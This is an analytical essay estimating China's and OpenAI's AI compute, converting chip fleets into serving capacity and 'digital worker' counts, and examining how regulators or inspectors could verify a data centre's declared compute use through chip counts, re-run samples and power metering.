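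The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Nick Corvino, tries to work backwards from use. Corvino estimates that China's chatbots, recommendation systems, surveillance and other services need 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. He assumes that chips installed for such services are busy 55 per cent of the time, which means about 431,000 of them. Training needs another 128,000. He then assumes that only 20 per cent of all China's chips are operating at any moment, with the rest in reserve, in transit, between jobs or not fully online:

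total stock = (431,000 + 128,000) / 0.20 = 2.8 million

Zakaria and Corvino didn't share their results until both had finished, and ChinaTalk finds the match with the supply-side total encouraging. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Corvino took the 20 per cent from conversations and commonly proposed figures, and his range of 10 to 30 per cent gives 1.9 to 5.6 million.

The calculation also seems to count some idle time twice. The figure of 431,000 chips for services already allows for them being idle 45 per cent of the time. If 20 per cent of the stock is operating at a given moment, only the chips in use should be divided by 20 per cent. There are 237,000 of these for services and about 102,000 for training, where Corvino assumes chips are busy 80 per cent of the time. The total stock then comes to 1.7 million, just below the bottom of ChinaTalk's range.

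### The H20 by arithmetic and by bandwidth

All these totals count chips by arithmetic speed, which particularly undervalues the H20 for serving. An H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed but more memory bandwidth, 4 terabytes per second compared with 3.35. China's 1.5 million H20s therefore count as 224,000 H100s by arithmetic speed and 1.8 million by bandwidth. Somala argued in *Ban the H20* in March 2025 that American controls had been designed to limit training and left China free to buy chips good at running models.

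The table converts the main chips in China both ways. It uses memory bandwidths from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* for the H100, H200 and B200, and commonly quoted specifications for the others: 2 terabytes per second for the A100 and A800, 1.6 for the Ascend 910B and 3.2 for the 910C.

| Chips in China | Number | H100s by arithmetic | H100s by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 and A800 | 319,000 | 101,000 | 190,000 |
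| H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | 1,790,000 |
| Smuggled, Epoch AI's median | 466,000 | 660,000 | about 700,000 |
| Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 | 290,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 | 620,000 |
| Total | 3.6 million | 1.8 million | 3.7 million |

Measured by bandwidth, China has about twice as much computing as the usual count suggests. The H20 makes up nearly half of the total instead of an eighth, and smuggled chips make up 19 per cent instead of 37.

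ChinaTalk calls the H20 arguably more powerful than the H100 for serving, but that depends on the workload. With Llama 3.1 70B at 16 bits and 64,000 tokens of context, the decode ceiling is about 1,200 tokens per second for eight H20s and 1,000 for eight H100s, partly because the H20 has more memory. At 8,000 tokens of context, arithmetic limits the H20s to about 7,400 tokens per second, compared with 8,000 for the H100s.

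The H20 is much slower than the H100 at prefill. For requests with about 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out at 8-bit precision, arithmetic alone would limit eight H20s to about 1,700 output tokens per second, compared with 11,600 for eight H100s. An operator would do better to run prefill on other chips and keep the H20s for decode.

Even in decode, the H20 does poorly with DeepSeek's models. Their compressed cache saves memory reads but requires more arithmetic per byte read. For every token already in the cache, DeepSeek-V3 reads 70 kilobytes and does about 17 million operations, or 240 operations per byte. In the time it takes to read one byte, an H800 can do about 295 operations at 16 bits and an H20 only 37.

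An H20's arithmetic speed limits it to 1,200 output tokens per second when running V3 with DeepSeek's average context of about 5,000 tokens. DeepSeek's H800s averaged 1,850 each in decode. If other chips handled prefill, all of China's H20s could generate at most 1.8 billion tokens per second with V3. Converting them to H800s by arithmetic speed would give 0.4 billion, and converting them by memory bandwidth would give 3.3 billion. An analyst has to know which models the chips will serve before choosing either conversion.

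### What the range means for serving capacity

DeepSeek's service averaged about 1,070 output tokens per second per H800, counting the chips used for prefill. At that rate, ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents could produce between 1.9 and 5.1 billion tokens per second if every chip were running and serving V3. If 10 to 30 per cent of the chips were operating, which is Corvino's figure, output would be between 190 million and 1.5 billion tokens per second. Some of those chips would be used for training, so fewer tokens would reach users.

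The number of chips running is slightly more uncertain than the number that exist. The true value could be higher than even the top figure of 5.1 billion, because that figure gives the H20s too little weight and assumes that DeepSeek's software of February 2025 is the best available.

For AI agents, the mix of chip generations could matter more than the total. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that, by Epoch AI's index for agent work, one GB300 can serve as many requests at once as eight H200s, although it is only about two and a half times as fast at arithmetic as one H200. The Blackwell chips that Chinese companies rent or smugglers bring in may therefore support many more agents than their share of H100-equivalents suggests.

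ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips deliver their rated performance, and says the quality of Huawei's hardware and software will remain an open question until outsiders can test them. Huawei's Ascend chips make up more than a third of China's computing power, measured by arithmetic throughput. If they were only half as efficient as Nvidia's, the same number of chips would give China about a fifth less serving capacity.

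## From OpenAI's gigawatts to a number of AI workers

Analysts disagree about how many chips China has. OpenAI, however, has disclosed the power of its whole fleet, so most of the uncertainty about its capacity comes from the share of chips that serve users, the size of the models and the number of tokens each piece of work takes.

OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, gave its computing capacity as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI treats these as year-end figures and converts them to H100-equivalents:

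| End of year | Disclosed power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 200 MW | 103,000 | 515 |
| 2024 | 600 MW | 386,000 | 643 |
| 2025 | 1,900 MW | 1,743,000 | 917 |

The 90 per cent interval for 2025 runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million, or from about 660 to 1,150 per disclosed megawatt.

OpenAI's power grew 9.5-fold in two years, while its computing capacity in H100-equivalents grew 17-fold because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. Epoch AI assumes that the mix of chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia sold outside China, after a delay for installation. Including its share of server and network power, an H100 needs about 1.45 kilowatts, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. A GB200 needs 2.09 kilowatts but counts as 2.53 H100s, which gives 1,210 H100-equivalents per megawatt. The A100, the generation before the H100, gives only about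 340. Under Epoch AI's assumption, OpenAI had roughly three Hopper chips for every two Blackwells at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 million chips in total if it had no older ones left.

The conversion could be wrong if OpenAI's figures refer to facility power. Epoch AI gives this a 10 per cent chance, partly because it would leave OpenAI with just over a million H100-equivalents, which seems low for what the company spent.

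OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, allows a separate estimate of its fleet. Epoch AI divides the rate of spending at each year's end by rental prices. This gives 506,000 H100-equivalents for the end of 2024, about a third more than the estimate from power, and 1.64 million for the end of 2025, 6 per cent less than the estimate from power. As a simpler check, if the fleet grew steadily during 2025, it averaged about 900,000 H100-equivalents, and $16.3 billion comes to about $2.07 per H100-equivalent per hour. That is close to the price of one-year H100 rentals during 2024, which was a little over $2 an hour.

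Both methods leave out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that including them might add about 25 per cent, and at most 50 per cent.

### The inference share

OpenAI doesn't publish how it divides its chips between research and serving, so analysts infer the split from spending. Epoch AI concludes that research and serving had roughly equal shares in 2025 and that research had the larger share in 2024.

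Estimates of OpenAI's inference spending conflict. For 2024, Epoch AI uses press reports that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference computing. Sacra, which publishes research for investors, gives $8.4 billion for 2025. According to TechSpot, OpenAI's accounts show that its cost of revenue, which is largely inference, rose from $2.65 billion to $7.5 billion. Where's Your Ed At's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference* cites documents with higher figures, $3.76 billion for 2024 and $8.67 billion for the first nine months of 2025. The table shows each figure divided by the cloud spending totals that Epoch AI uses.

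| Basis | Inference in 2024 | Share of $6.8 billion | Inference in 2025 | Share of $16.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported inference costs | $1.8 billion | 26% | $8.4 billion | 52% |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | 39% | $7.5 billion | 46% |
| Documents on inference costs | $3.76 billion | 55% | $8.67 billion by September | at least 53% |

The last row's spending for nine months exceeds Sacra's figure for the whole year, so at least one figure is wrong or they measure different things. At the same monthly rate, the documents would imply $11.6 billion for the year and an inference share of 71 per cent. A range of about 45 to 70 per cent covers all three estimates for 2025, and the range for 2024 is wider. For comparison, Epoch AI infers that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference and $4.1 billion on training in 2025, so inference was 40 per cent of the two combined.

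A share of spending can differ from a share of chips. Friar writes that OpenAI trains its best models on premium hardware and serves high-volume work on cheaper infrastructure. But the difference is probably small. In a SemiAnalysis price survey from August 2025, which Epoch AI cites, three-year rentals cost $1.30 an hour for an H100 and $3.30 for a GB200, or $1.30 per H100-equivalent for both. The H200 and GB300 cost about a fifth more per H100-equivalent.

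An operator can change the share of its chips used for serving within hours, as DeepSeek did every night. Friar describes computing as an "actively managed portfolio". If OpenAI moved all its research chips to serving, its serving capacity would roughly double with no new construction and perhaps no visible change in power use. It could not move the chips that Microsoft runs from serving to research, because it doesn't control them.

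The share also depends on whether it includes the models that a company runs for itself. In its forecast for 2025, AI 2027 allocated 30 per cent of a leading company's computing to customers and another 25 per cent to generating training data, automating research and monitoring other models. A count of AI workers should include those that work inside the company, so the share used for customers alone is too low.

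### From tokens to digital workers

In October 2025, before OpenAI released its figure for the end of that year, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" the company could deploy:

digital workers = tokens the models process per day / tokens a person processes per working day

Epoch AI estimated the number of tokens in two ways. The first started with 1.1 million H100-equivalents, of which 44 per cent, or about 480,000, were for inference. At their full rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic, these could do about 8 × 10^25 operations a day. Epoch AI assumed that they achieve 5 to 30 per cent of that, and used a round figure of 10^25. (DeepSeek's chips achieved about 10 per cent on the day for which it published figures, counting new input as well as output.) At two operations per active parameter, GPT-5 needs between 100 and 600 billion operations per token. This gives 17 to 100 trillion tokens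 a day, which Epoch AI reports as 10 to 100 trillion.

The other calculation starts from usage. ChatGPT users sent 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier, so Epoch AI expected about 4 billion a day by September. At 4,000 tokens per message, that makes 16 trillion tokens a day, and OpenAI's business with software developers would add about 4 trillion more. Epoch AI combined this total of 20 trillion with the hardware calculation and settled on a median of 19 trillion tokens a day, or 220 million per second.

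The overlap between the two estimates is encouraging because the calculation from messages doesn't require the size of the model. But that calculation depends just as heavily on the assumed 4,000 tokens per message. With 800 output tokens per message, the average for requests on OpenRouter, the total would be only 4 trillion. Epoch AI also switches between tokens that the models "process" and tokens that they "generate". If the 19 trillion include new input in the same proportion as at DeepSeek, only about 7 trillion are output.

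Epoch AI assumed that people think at 380 words per minute, which comes to about 182,000 words, or 240,000 tokens, over eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million digital workers.

This treats a token from GPT-5 as equal to a token of human thought. Epoch AI therefore also looked at software tasks from METR, a research organisation that tests how long a task AI systems can complete. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on tasks that take a person an hour. An eight-hour day would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers. The combined estimate had a median of 7 million workers and a 90 per cent interval of 400,000 to around 300 million.

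"7 million digital workers" means that OpenAI's models, running around the clock, produce as much in 24 hours as 7 million people do in an eight-hour working day. The comparison covers only tasks that the models can already do.

### Seven million or tens of millions

The article's summary gives a higher figure than seven million. There, Epoch AI believes that OpenAI can deploy "tens of millions of digital workers" on a narrow set of tasks. A comparison in the text also implies a higher figure. If a human brain performs 10^15 operations per second, OpenAI's 10^25 operations a day are equivalent to about 100,000 brains. Epoch AI calls this around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, which would make the estimate 50 million, while seven million is only 70 times as large as 100,000.

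The summary and the comparison may come from an earlier version of the calculation with a higher median. They would also fit an average of the two methods, since the middle of the range from METR's tasks is about 7.6 million, and the geometric mean of that and 80 million is about 25 million. The published median of 7 million is close to what METR's tasks give alone, and the comparison with human thought mainly raises the upper end of the interval. Tens of millions is also well within the interval, but 7 million is the better central estimate to quote because Epoch AI gives it with an interval and a derivation.

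A rougher calculation gives a lower number. Milkweed's *Compute as People* uses prices to estimate that an H100 does an hour of expert labour in half an hour, again on tasks that models can already solve. At that rate, 480,000 H100-equivalents running for 24 hours would do 23 million hours of work, as much as 2.9 million digital workers each working an eight-hour day.

All these figures are for autumn 2025. If half of the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had by December served users, Epoch AI's median would rise to about 13 million, assuming the same models and the same number of tokens per task.

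### Model size, tokens per task and success rate

Epoch AI's range for GPT-5's active parameters spans a factor of six, so the number of tokens the hardware could produce does too. The range for how fully the chips are used widens this by another factor of six, giving 7 to 250 trillion tokens a day. With the other inputs at their central values, that corresponds to 2.5 to 90 million digital workers.

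Even a correct parameter count for GPT-5 wouldn't be enough to work out the average computing needed per token. Epoch AI notes in its analysis of OpenAI's profits that the company was running several models at once, including the older GPT-4o. The average depends on how users divide their requests among these models. Epoch AI's calculation also counts only arithmetic, so it can account for the memory limit on long texts only by assuming lower use of the chips.

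The number of tokens per task matters at least as much, and so does how often the model succeeds. If a model succeeds in half its attempts, each finished task takes two attempts on average, so

digital workers = tokens per day × success rate / (8 × tokens per hour of human work)

With 19 trillion tokens a day, the results are:

| Tokens per hour of human work | Every attempt succeeds | Half succeed | One in five succeeds |
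|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 (speed of human thought) | 79 million | 40 million | 16 million |
| 100,000 | 24 million | 12 million | 4.8 million |
| 1,000,000 | 2.4 million | 1.2 million | 480,000 |

The table usually understates the burden of failed attempts because it assumes that spotting them takes no effort. Automated tests make this nearly true for some programming tasks. For a legal opinion or a market analysis, a person may have to read the whole answer, and the number of useful AI workers then depends on how many people are available to check their work.

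OpenAI's experience suggests that supervision matters even in technical work. In 2026 the company published data on how its researchers use agents. The investor Tunguz reports from these data that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. He also reads the data as showing that spending on computing rose 40-fold while hours of work only tripled. If that is right, each hour of work took about 13 times as much computing as before. Harder tasks may explain part of the increase, but anyone who assumed a constant number of tokens per hour would have overestimated the growth in AI labour by the same factor.

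### Forecast copies and counted agents

AI 2027 published its forecast in April 2025, so it predates GPT-5 and Epoch AI's estimate. It counts copies of a model running at the same time, each at a given speed. For a leading company that spends 6 per cent of its computing on automating its own research, it forecast:

| Quarter of 2027 | Copies | Tokens per second per copy | Parameters | All copies, tokens per second |
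|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300,000 | 230 | 10 trillion | 69 million |
| Second | 400,000 | 290 | 10 trillion | 116 million |
| Third | 500,000 | 360 | 5 trillion | 180 million |
| Fourth | 600,000 | 430 | 2 trillion | 258 million |

Running the million copies in the forecast's summary at 500 words per second each would require about two and a half times the tokens in the table's last row.

The total in the last row is close to the 220 million tokens per second that Epoch AI estimated for all of OpenAI in 2025. The worker counts look very different because they use different units. At 430 tokens per second, a copy runs about 50 times as fast as human thought by Epoch AI's measure, and it works 24 hours a day instead of eight. If one token did as much work as a token of human thought, the 600,000 copies would therefore count as 93 million digital workers. OpenAI's tokens in 2025 would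 have been enough for 4.4 million copies writing at 50 tokens per second.

AI 2027 also estimated how much total output falls when copies run faster, using a model with 10 trillion parameters on 1,000 powerful, hypothetical 2027 inference chips. With one copy of the weights on each chip and memory full, the system could serve 440,000 requests at 45 tokens per second each. With the weights spread over groups of ten chips and only ten requests per group, it could serve 1,000 requests at 1,350 tokens per second each. Speed rises 30-fold but total output falls by a factor of 15, so a forecast of the number of copies means little unless it also gives their speed.

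AI 2027's forecast has so far been more accurate about hardware than about how companies use it. For 2025, it predicted that a leading company would have an average of a million H100-equivalents and spend $16 billion on computing, both close to the later figures for OpenAI. It predicted revenue of $14 billion, and The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), which cites audited accounts obtained by the Financial Times, gives about $13 billion. But AI 2027 allocated 30 per cent of computing to customers, well below the share OpenAI seems to have spent on them. AI 2027 described its split of computing as "a best guess not an informed forecast".

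The 6 per cent for research automation is deliberately low, because AI 2027 reasoned that more AI researchers would leave the company short of computing for their experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* also doubts the common assumption that a developer would train an AI researcher on a large cluster and then fill the same cluster with millions of copies of it. Dividing all of a company's computing by the needs of one worker gives an upper bound, and the company may have good reasons to stay well below it.

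Counts of agents in use are rare. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents ran at once on an internal platform. That is a tenth of the number AI 2027 forecast for early 2027, but the count covers only one platform at one company, and agents that wait for other software may produce few tokens.

It is also weak evidence of Anthropic's capacity. At the rates Nvidia published for agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, 30,000 agents would need about 520 GB300s or 21,000 H200s. Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the agents would have used between 0.1 and 2 per cent of its capacity. Claude's size is unknown and its agents may be more demanding, but even if they needed ten times as many chips, most of the fleet would be free for other work.

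### Whether hardware tracks deployed capability

These calculations hold the model fixed. Sceptics of hardware estimates argue that the relation between chips and capability changes too quickly for a chip count to be very useful. Epoch AI found that open models small enough to run on a personal computer match the best models from less than a year earlier. A task that needed the best model in a data centre last autumn may therefore need only a single consumer graphics card now. Distillation is one way this happens. AI 2027's forecast assumed that distillation would shrink the most capable model from 10 trillion to 2 trillion parameters within 2027, while the model became far more capable.

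A threshold written in chips loses its meaning as the computing needed for a given task falls. If that computing falls by half, a fixed stock of chips can do twice as many of those tasks, and a stock that was once too small to matter may start to matter.

The sceptics also point to run-time reasoning, the gains from longer thinking or repeated attempts. If attempts are independent and a test can recognise a correct answer, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

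1 − (1 − p)^k

where p is the chance for a single attempt. A model that solves a problem 20 per cent of the time would solve it 89 per cent of the time in ten attempts. Real attempts are less independent than this, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 could do an hour of debugging for $1 to $10, while a software engineer would cost $50 to $100, so the budget often allows more attempts. An operator with few chips could therefore concentrate them on a few valuable problems. Epoch AI's median estimate implies about 15 digital workers per H100-equivalent, so even 1,000 H100s could do the work of about 15,000 people on suitable tasks. A small chip count would do little to reassure a monitor worried about one dangerous task rather than mass automation.

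Defenders of hardware estimates reply that every extra attempt takes chip time, so an operator who makes ten attempts at each problem can handle only a tenth as many problems. Run-time reasoning makes capability depend more on hardware than answering everything in one pass would.

OpenAI argues that computing limits how much it can do. Friar says that the company's ability to serve customers, measured by revenue, "directly tracks available compute". Annualised revenue grew tenfold, from $2 billion in 2023 to over $20 billion in 2025, while power grew 9.5-fold. Three data points can't show whether computing drove revenue or the reverse, since revenue also pays for computing. Revenue also tracked the number of chips less closely than it tracked power. H100-equivalents grew 17-fold, so revenue per H100-equivalent fell from about $19,000 to $11,500.

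Prices are better evidence, because they would fall if efficiency gains had left chips idle. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that hourly GPU rental prices had risen by about 30 per cent that year. OpenAI calls computing a "gating factor" in research and says it may matter more as other obstacles disappear. Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the use of coding agents and the supply of computing had both grown, so the record doesn't show which was responsible.

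Hardware also allows rough comparisons between companies at one date, when all of them can use similar chips and many of the same techniques. Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 are:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
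| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI almost certainly had more computing capacity than SpaceXAI, but the intervals are too wide to say whether it had more than Google DeepMind. Anthropic's figure relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, although Anthropic reportedly spent 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on computing that year. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's cheaper chips from Google and Amazon, or rapid growth late in the year, could explain the difference.

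Ranking the companies by computing power is more useful for estimating how much work each could do with models of similar quality than for comparing their models' abilities. In May 2026, Epoch AI judged Google DeepMind to be behind OpenAI and Anthropic at programming with agents, although Google DeepMind probably had more computing power than Anthropic a few months earlier.

### How fast hardware and efficiency are changing

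An estimate goes out of date as the number of chips and the computing each task needs change. OpenAI's power tripled each year to the end of 2025, and its H100-equivalents roughly quadrupled. Outside forecasts cited by Epoch AI put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 gigawatts each at the end of 2026. That would again roughly triple OpenAI's power, and roughly quadruple its H100-equivalents if chips keep improving. OpenAI's own forecast for 2027, a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts, suggests slower growth. If it means 12, power would multiply by about 2.5 each year from 2025.

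Estimates of the global stock of AI chips differ more on its growth than on its size. Epoch AI finds that the stock tripled in 2025, while AI 2027 forecast growth of 2.25 times a year. But AI 2027 started from a higher figure for 2024, so its forecast of 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 was close to the 20 million that Epoch AI estimates chip designers had sold.

OpenAI and Anthropic can't outgrow the rest of the industry for long. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies start with a fifth of the world's AI computing and quadruple their share of the hardware every year while the world total triples. Within five years they would hold about four-fifths of the total, and their growth would then depend on how fast the world can make chips.

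The rate of efficiency gains is harder to estimate because it depends on what one holds fixed. For one model on one type of chip, software alone raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's output on B200s by 1.7 times in 43 days, while R1's output on H200s did not change in four months. For a fixed level of ability, Epoch AI's finding about personal computers suggests that hardware needs fall much more within a year, but benchmark scores may overstate how well small models do on unfamiliar work. AI 2027's fivefold reduction in model size assumes that AI systems already do most of the research. Tunguz's reading of OpenAI's data suggests that computing per hour of work done has been rising steeply as people give agents longer and harder tasks.

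These rates are compatible. The cost of last year's work can fall while companies spend the savings, and more, on work that no model could do before. The growth in a fleet's capacity for last year's work is the growth in chips multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If OpenAI's computing quadruples and the computing needed for a given task halves, the fleet can do eight times as much of that work. Work that only the newest models can do requires a new measurement of tokens per task, because the old one may be too high or too low.

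## A data centre under inspection

Operators know most of what outsiders have to guess about serving capacity, and a law or treaty could require them to report it or let inspectors check it. Existing laws require some reporting on chips and power, but don't routinely require token counts.

### What the law requires

Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden in October 2023, required the US Commerce Department to collect the location and total computing power of large AI clusters. Until the department set its own threshold, the requirement covered clusters in one data centre with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. The order didn't specify the number of bits per operation, so the threshold could mean about 100,000 H100s at 16 bits or 50,000 at 8 bits. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly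 reports in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 before the rule was final.

The European Union collects power figures from much smaller sites. Under its Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power must report that power and their energy use every year. About 345 H100s, with their servers and network, reach the threshold. Dividing a site's energy use by what it would use at full power gives its average load. But without knowing the chip type, a regulator would still have to allow for the 17-fold range in output from one megawatt. The public database shows only aggregated figures.

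The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computing used for training and each model's known or estimated energy consumption. They must also notify the European Commission when training passes 10^25 operations. To check compliance, the Commission can request further information, which could include chip counts or token logs, but developers don't have to submit these regularly.

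In the United States, export licences give BIS the type, number and buyer of chips going abroad. The remote-access rule of November 2026 sets its threshold in rated arithmetic performance, so applying it requires a chip count but no figures for power or tokens. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

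| Rule | Chips | Power | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, until January 2025 | Rated computing power of very large clusters | No | No |
| EU energy reporting | No | Installed IT power and yearly energy use | No |
| EU AI Act | Only on request | Energy consumption of a model | Only on request |
| US export licences | Type and number of exported chips | No | No |
| California's frontier AI law | No | No | No |

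*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers report each customer's computing to BIS twice a year, using the formula

compute = rated operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

where utilisation is the fraction of the rated speed that the chips achieve. This would show how much arithmetic a customer had used, but converting it to tokens would still require the size of the model.

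### A declared site with 10,000 H100s

Two proposals for verifying international agreements go much further, one by Baker and colleagues and the other by Scher and Thiergart (2024) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Both rely on compute accounting, in which inspectors establish how much computing a site did or could have done, check how much of it the operator's declared work explains, and ask whether the remainder would be enough for a violation.

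Suppose a site declares 10,000 H100s, and inspectors examine its last 90 days of operation. They first count the chips and check their unique identifiers. Scher and Thiergart also propose installing cameras to confirm that nobody adds or removes chips between visits. Over 90 days, 10,000 chips provide 21.6 million chip-hours, in which they could perform 7.7 × 10^25 operations at their rated 16-bit speed.

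The operator declares a training run of 10^25 operations and a service running DeepSeek-V3. The service used 12 million chip-hours, and it handled as much new input and produced as much output per chip as DeepSeek's own service did in February 2025. It therefore computed about 120 trillion tokens, including 46 trillion of output. Each token takes two operations for each of the model's 37 billion active parameters, so the service performed 8.9 × 10^24 operations.

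The declared work adds up to 1.9 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the theoretical peak. The other three-quarters isn't evidence of a violation, because chips don't reach their rated speed. Baker and colleagues note that utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. One of their methods therefore converts the declared work into chip-hours:

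chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (rated operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

The inspectors then compare the result with the hours that the chips were active. They assume a high utilisation, so that an unusually efficient operator doesn't get credit for more hours than the work took. For training, Baker and colleagues describe about 50 per cent as common. For serving, the inspectors could use the rate implied by LMSYS's replication of DeepSeek's system, which is about 30 per cent higher than DeepSeek's own. If the training run in fact achieved 40 per cent, the accounts look like this:

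| Declared work | Amount | Chip-hours used | Chip-hours accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10^25 operations | 7.0 million | 5.6 million |
| Serving | 120 trillion tokens | 12.0 million | 9.2 million |
| Total | | 19.0 million | 14.8 million |

The inspectors can't account for 4.2 million chip-hours, or 22 per cent of the active time, even though the operator declared everything. That is as much as 1,900 chips provide in 90 days. At 50 per cent utilisation, those chips could do 7.5 × 10^24 operations in that time, three-quarters as many as the declared training run took. If they were H200s running DeepSeek V4 Pro, they could serve about 2,700 agents at once.

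Two-thirds of the gap comes from serving. The efficient rate for serving is harder to determine because it depends heavily on request length and the speed per user, so a declaration that gave only the total number of tokens would be nearly useless for this calculation.

Inspectors could shrink the gap by measuring how fast the site's own software runs the declared work. If they knew the true rates to within 5 per cent, only about 950,000 chip-hours would remain unaccounted for, equivalent to 440 chips. Baker and colleagues also suggest helping operators reach the assumed efficiency. This would avoid false alarms but would mean transferring technology, possibly to a rival state.

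### Re-running a sample

The accounts are accurate only if the declaration is, so inspectors also have to check that the declared work took place. Under both proposals, the operator would keep a record of the model versions, inputs, outputs and settings. Inspectors would re-run random samples from this record on a cluster that both sides trust and compare the results.

Inspectors can catch widespread false declarations by re-running a small random sample of the work, provided that re-running a falsely declared piece always exposes it. If 5 per cent of pieces were falsely declared, a sample of 100 would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one, by the same formula as for repeated attempts at a problem. If 1 per cent were, the chance would be 63 per cent with 100 pieces and 95 per cent with 300.

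Re-running one in every 100,000 of the site's requests would take only 120 chip-hours at the service's normal efficiency. But a trusted cluster would probably be small and less efficient. The check would take roughly 40 hours on 16 chips at the rate of LMSYS's first system, which used two servers. It would cover several hundred thousand requests if each had about 1,000 tokens of output, far more than are statistically necessary.

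The results may not match exactly even when the operator is honest. Models often generate words with some randomness, and chips can round numbers differently depending on the order in which they add them. In some mixture-of-experts models, the choice of experts for one request depends on the other requests in the batch. Baker and colleagues describe six such obstacles and suggest a remedy for each, such as recording the random seeds, using whole-number arithmetic and re-running entire batches. Re-running batches could take a lot of computation for a service like DeepSeek's, with thousands of users in each batch.

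Storing the records is cheap compared with the chip time. At four bytes per token, 120 trillion tokens take up 480 terabytes, which would cost about $22,000 to store at the price Baker and colleagues use for drives, $90 for two terabytes. The 12 million chip-hours cost $24 million at $2 each. Confidentiality is a harder problem, because the records may contain medical data or state secrets, and re-running them requires the model's weights. The trusted cluster would therefore have to be secure enough that only the result of the check could leave it.

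*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes another check on the records. A device would capture all traffic entering and leaving the data centre and store a timestamped hash of it, a short code that changes if the data change. The operator could later show that its declared work matches the hashes. The check wouldn't show whether that work complied with the rules.

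### Operations executed and operations needed

Instead of counting hours, inspectors could estimate how many operations the chips executed and compare that with the number the declared work needed. These numbers differ even at an honest site. For a training run that needs 10^25 operations, the chips might execute 1.5 × 10^25. Chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later, which adds about a third if every result is recalculated once. The rest could come from other repeated work, such as redoing steps after a crash.

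Baker and colleagues allow for this with a ratio:

executed operations accounted for = declared operations × (executed operations / needed operations)

The most cautious inspectors would set the ratio to 1, which would leave 5 × 10^24 operations in this example unexplained. A ratio of 1.5 would account for all of them, but it would allow too many operations for an operator whose software repeats less work. An agreement could also require operators to avoid recalculation, but this would make their computing substantially less efficient.

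According to Baker and colleagues, the number of operations executed in serving is by default equal to the number needed, which makes this method easier to apply. Speculative decoding is an exception because the main model also processes draft tokens that it then rejects. If it checks five tokens per pass and keeps 3.4 on average, it executes about 1.5 operations for each one needed, the same ratio as in the training example.

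Reusing stored caches has the opposite effect, because the service handles some tokens without computing them. On the day covered by DeepSeek's disclosure, the service handled 776 billion tokens but computed only 434 billion. An inspector who multiplied all 776 billion by the operations per token would overestimate the arithmetic required by a factor of 1.8. A usable declaration would have to list cached input, new input and output separately, and state how many drafted tokens the model rejected.

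### What a power meter adds

Meters on each server's power supply can show when its chips were active, which gives the chip-hours for the accounts. Inspectors can also use the readings to check whether the declared work fits the energy used. Suppose they re-run some of the site's requests on its own servers and find that each chip draws 540 watts. The 12 million chip-hours of serving should then have used about 6.5 gigawatt-hours. A much higher reading would mean that the sample was unrepresentative or that the chips also did something else, and inspectors would have to find out which.

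A power reading is much harder to interpret if the work is unknown. The number of operations is the energy used multiplied by the operations per joule, which depends on the kind of work. At 540 watts, a chip serving V3 at DeepSeek's rate does about 0.4 trillion operations per joule. A chip in the training run would do about 0.85 trillion if it drew its full 700 watts. The same energy could therefore correspond to about twice as many operations in training as in serving.

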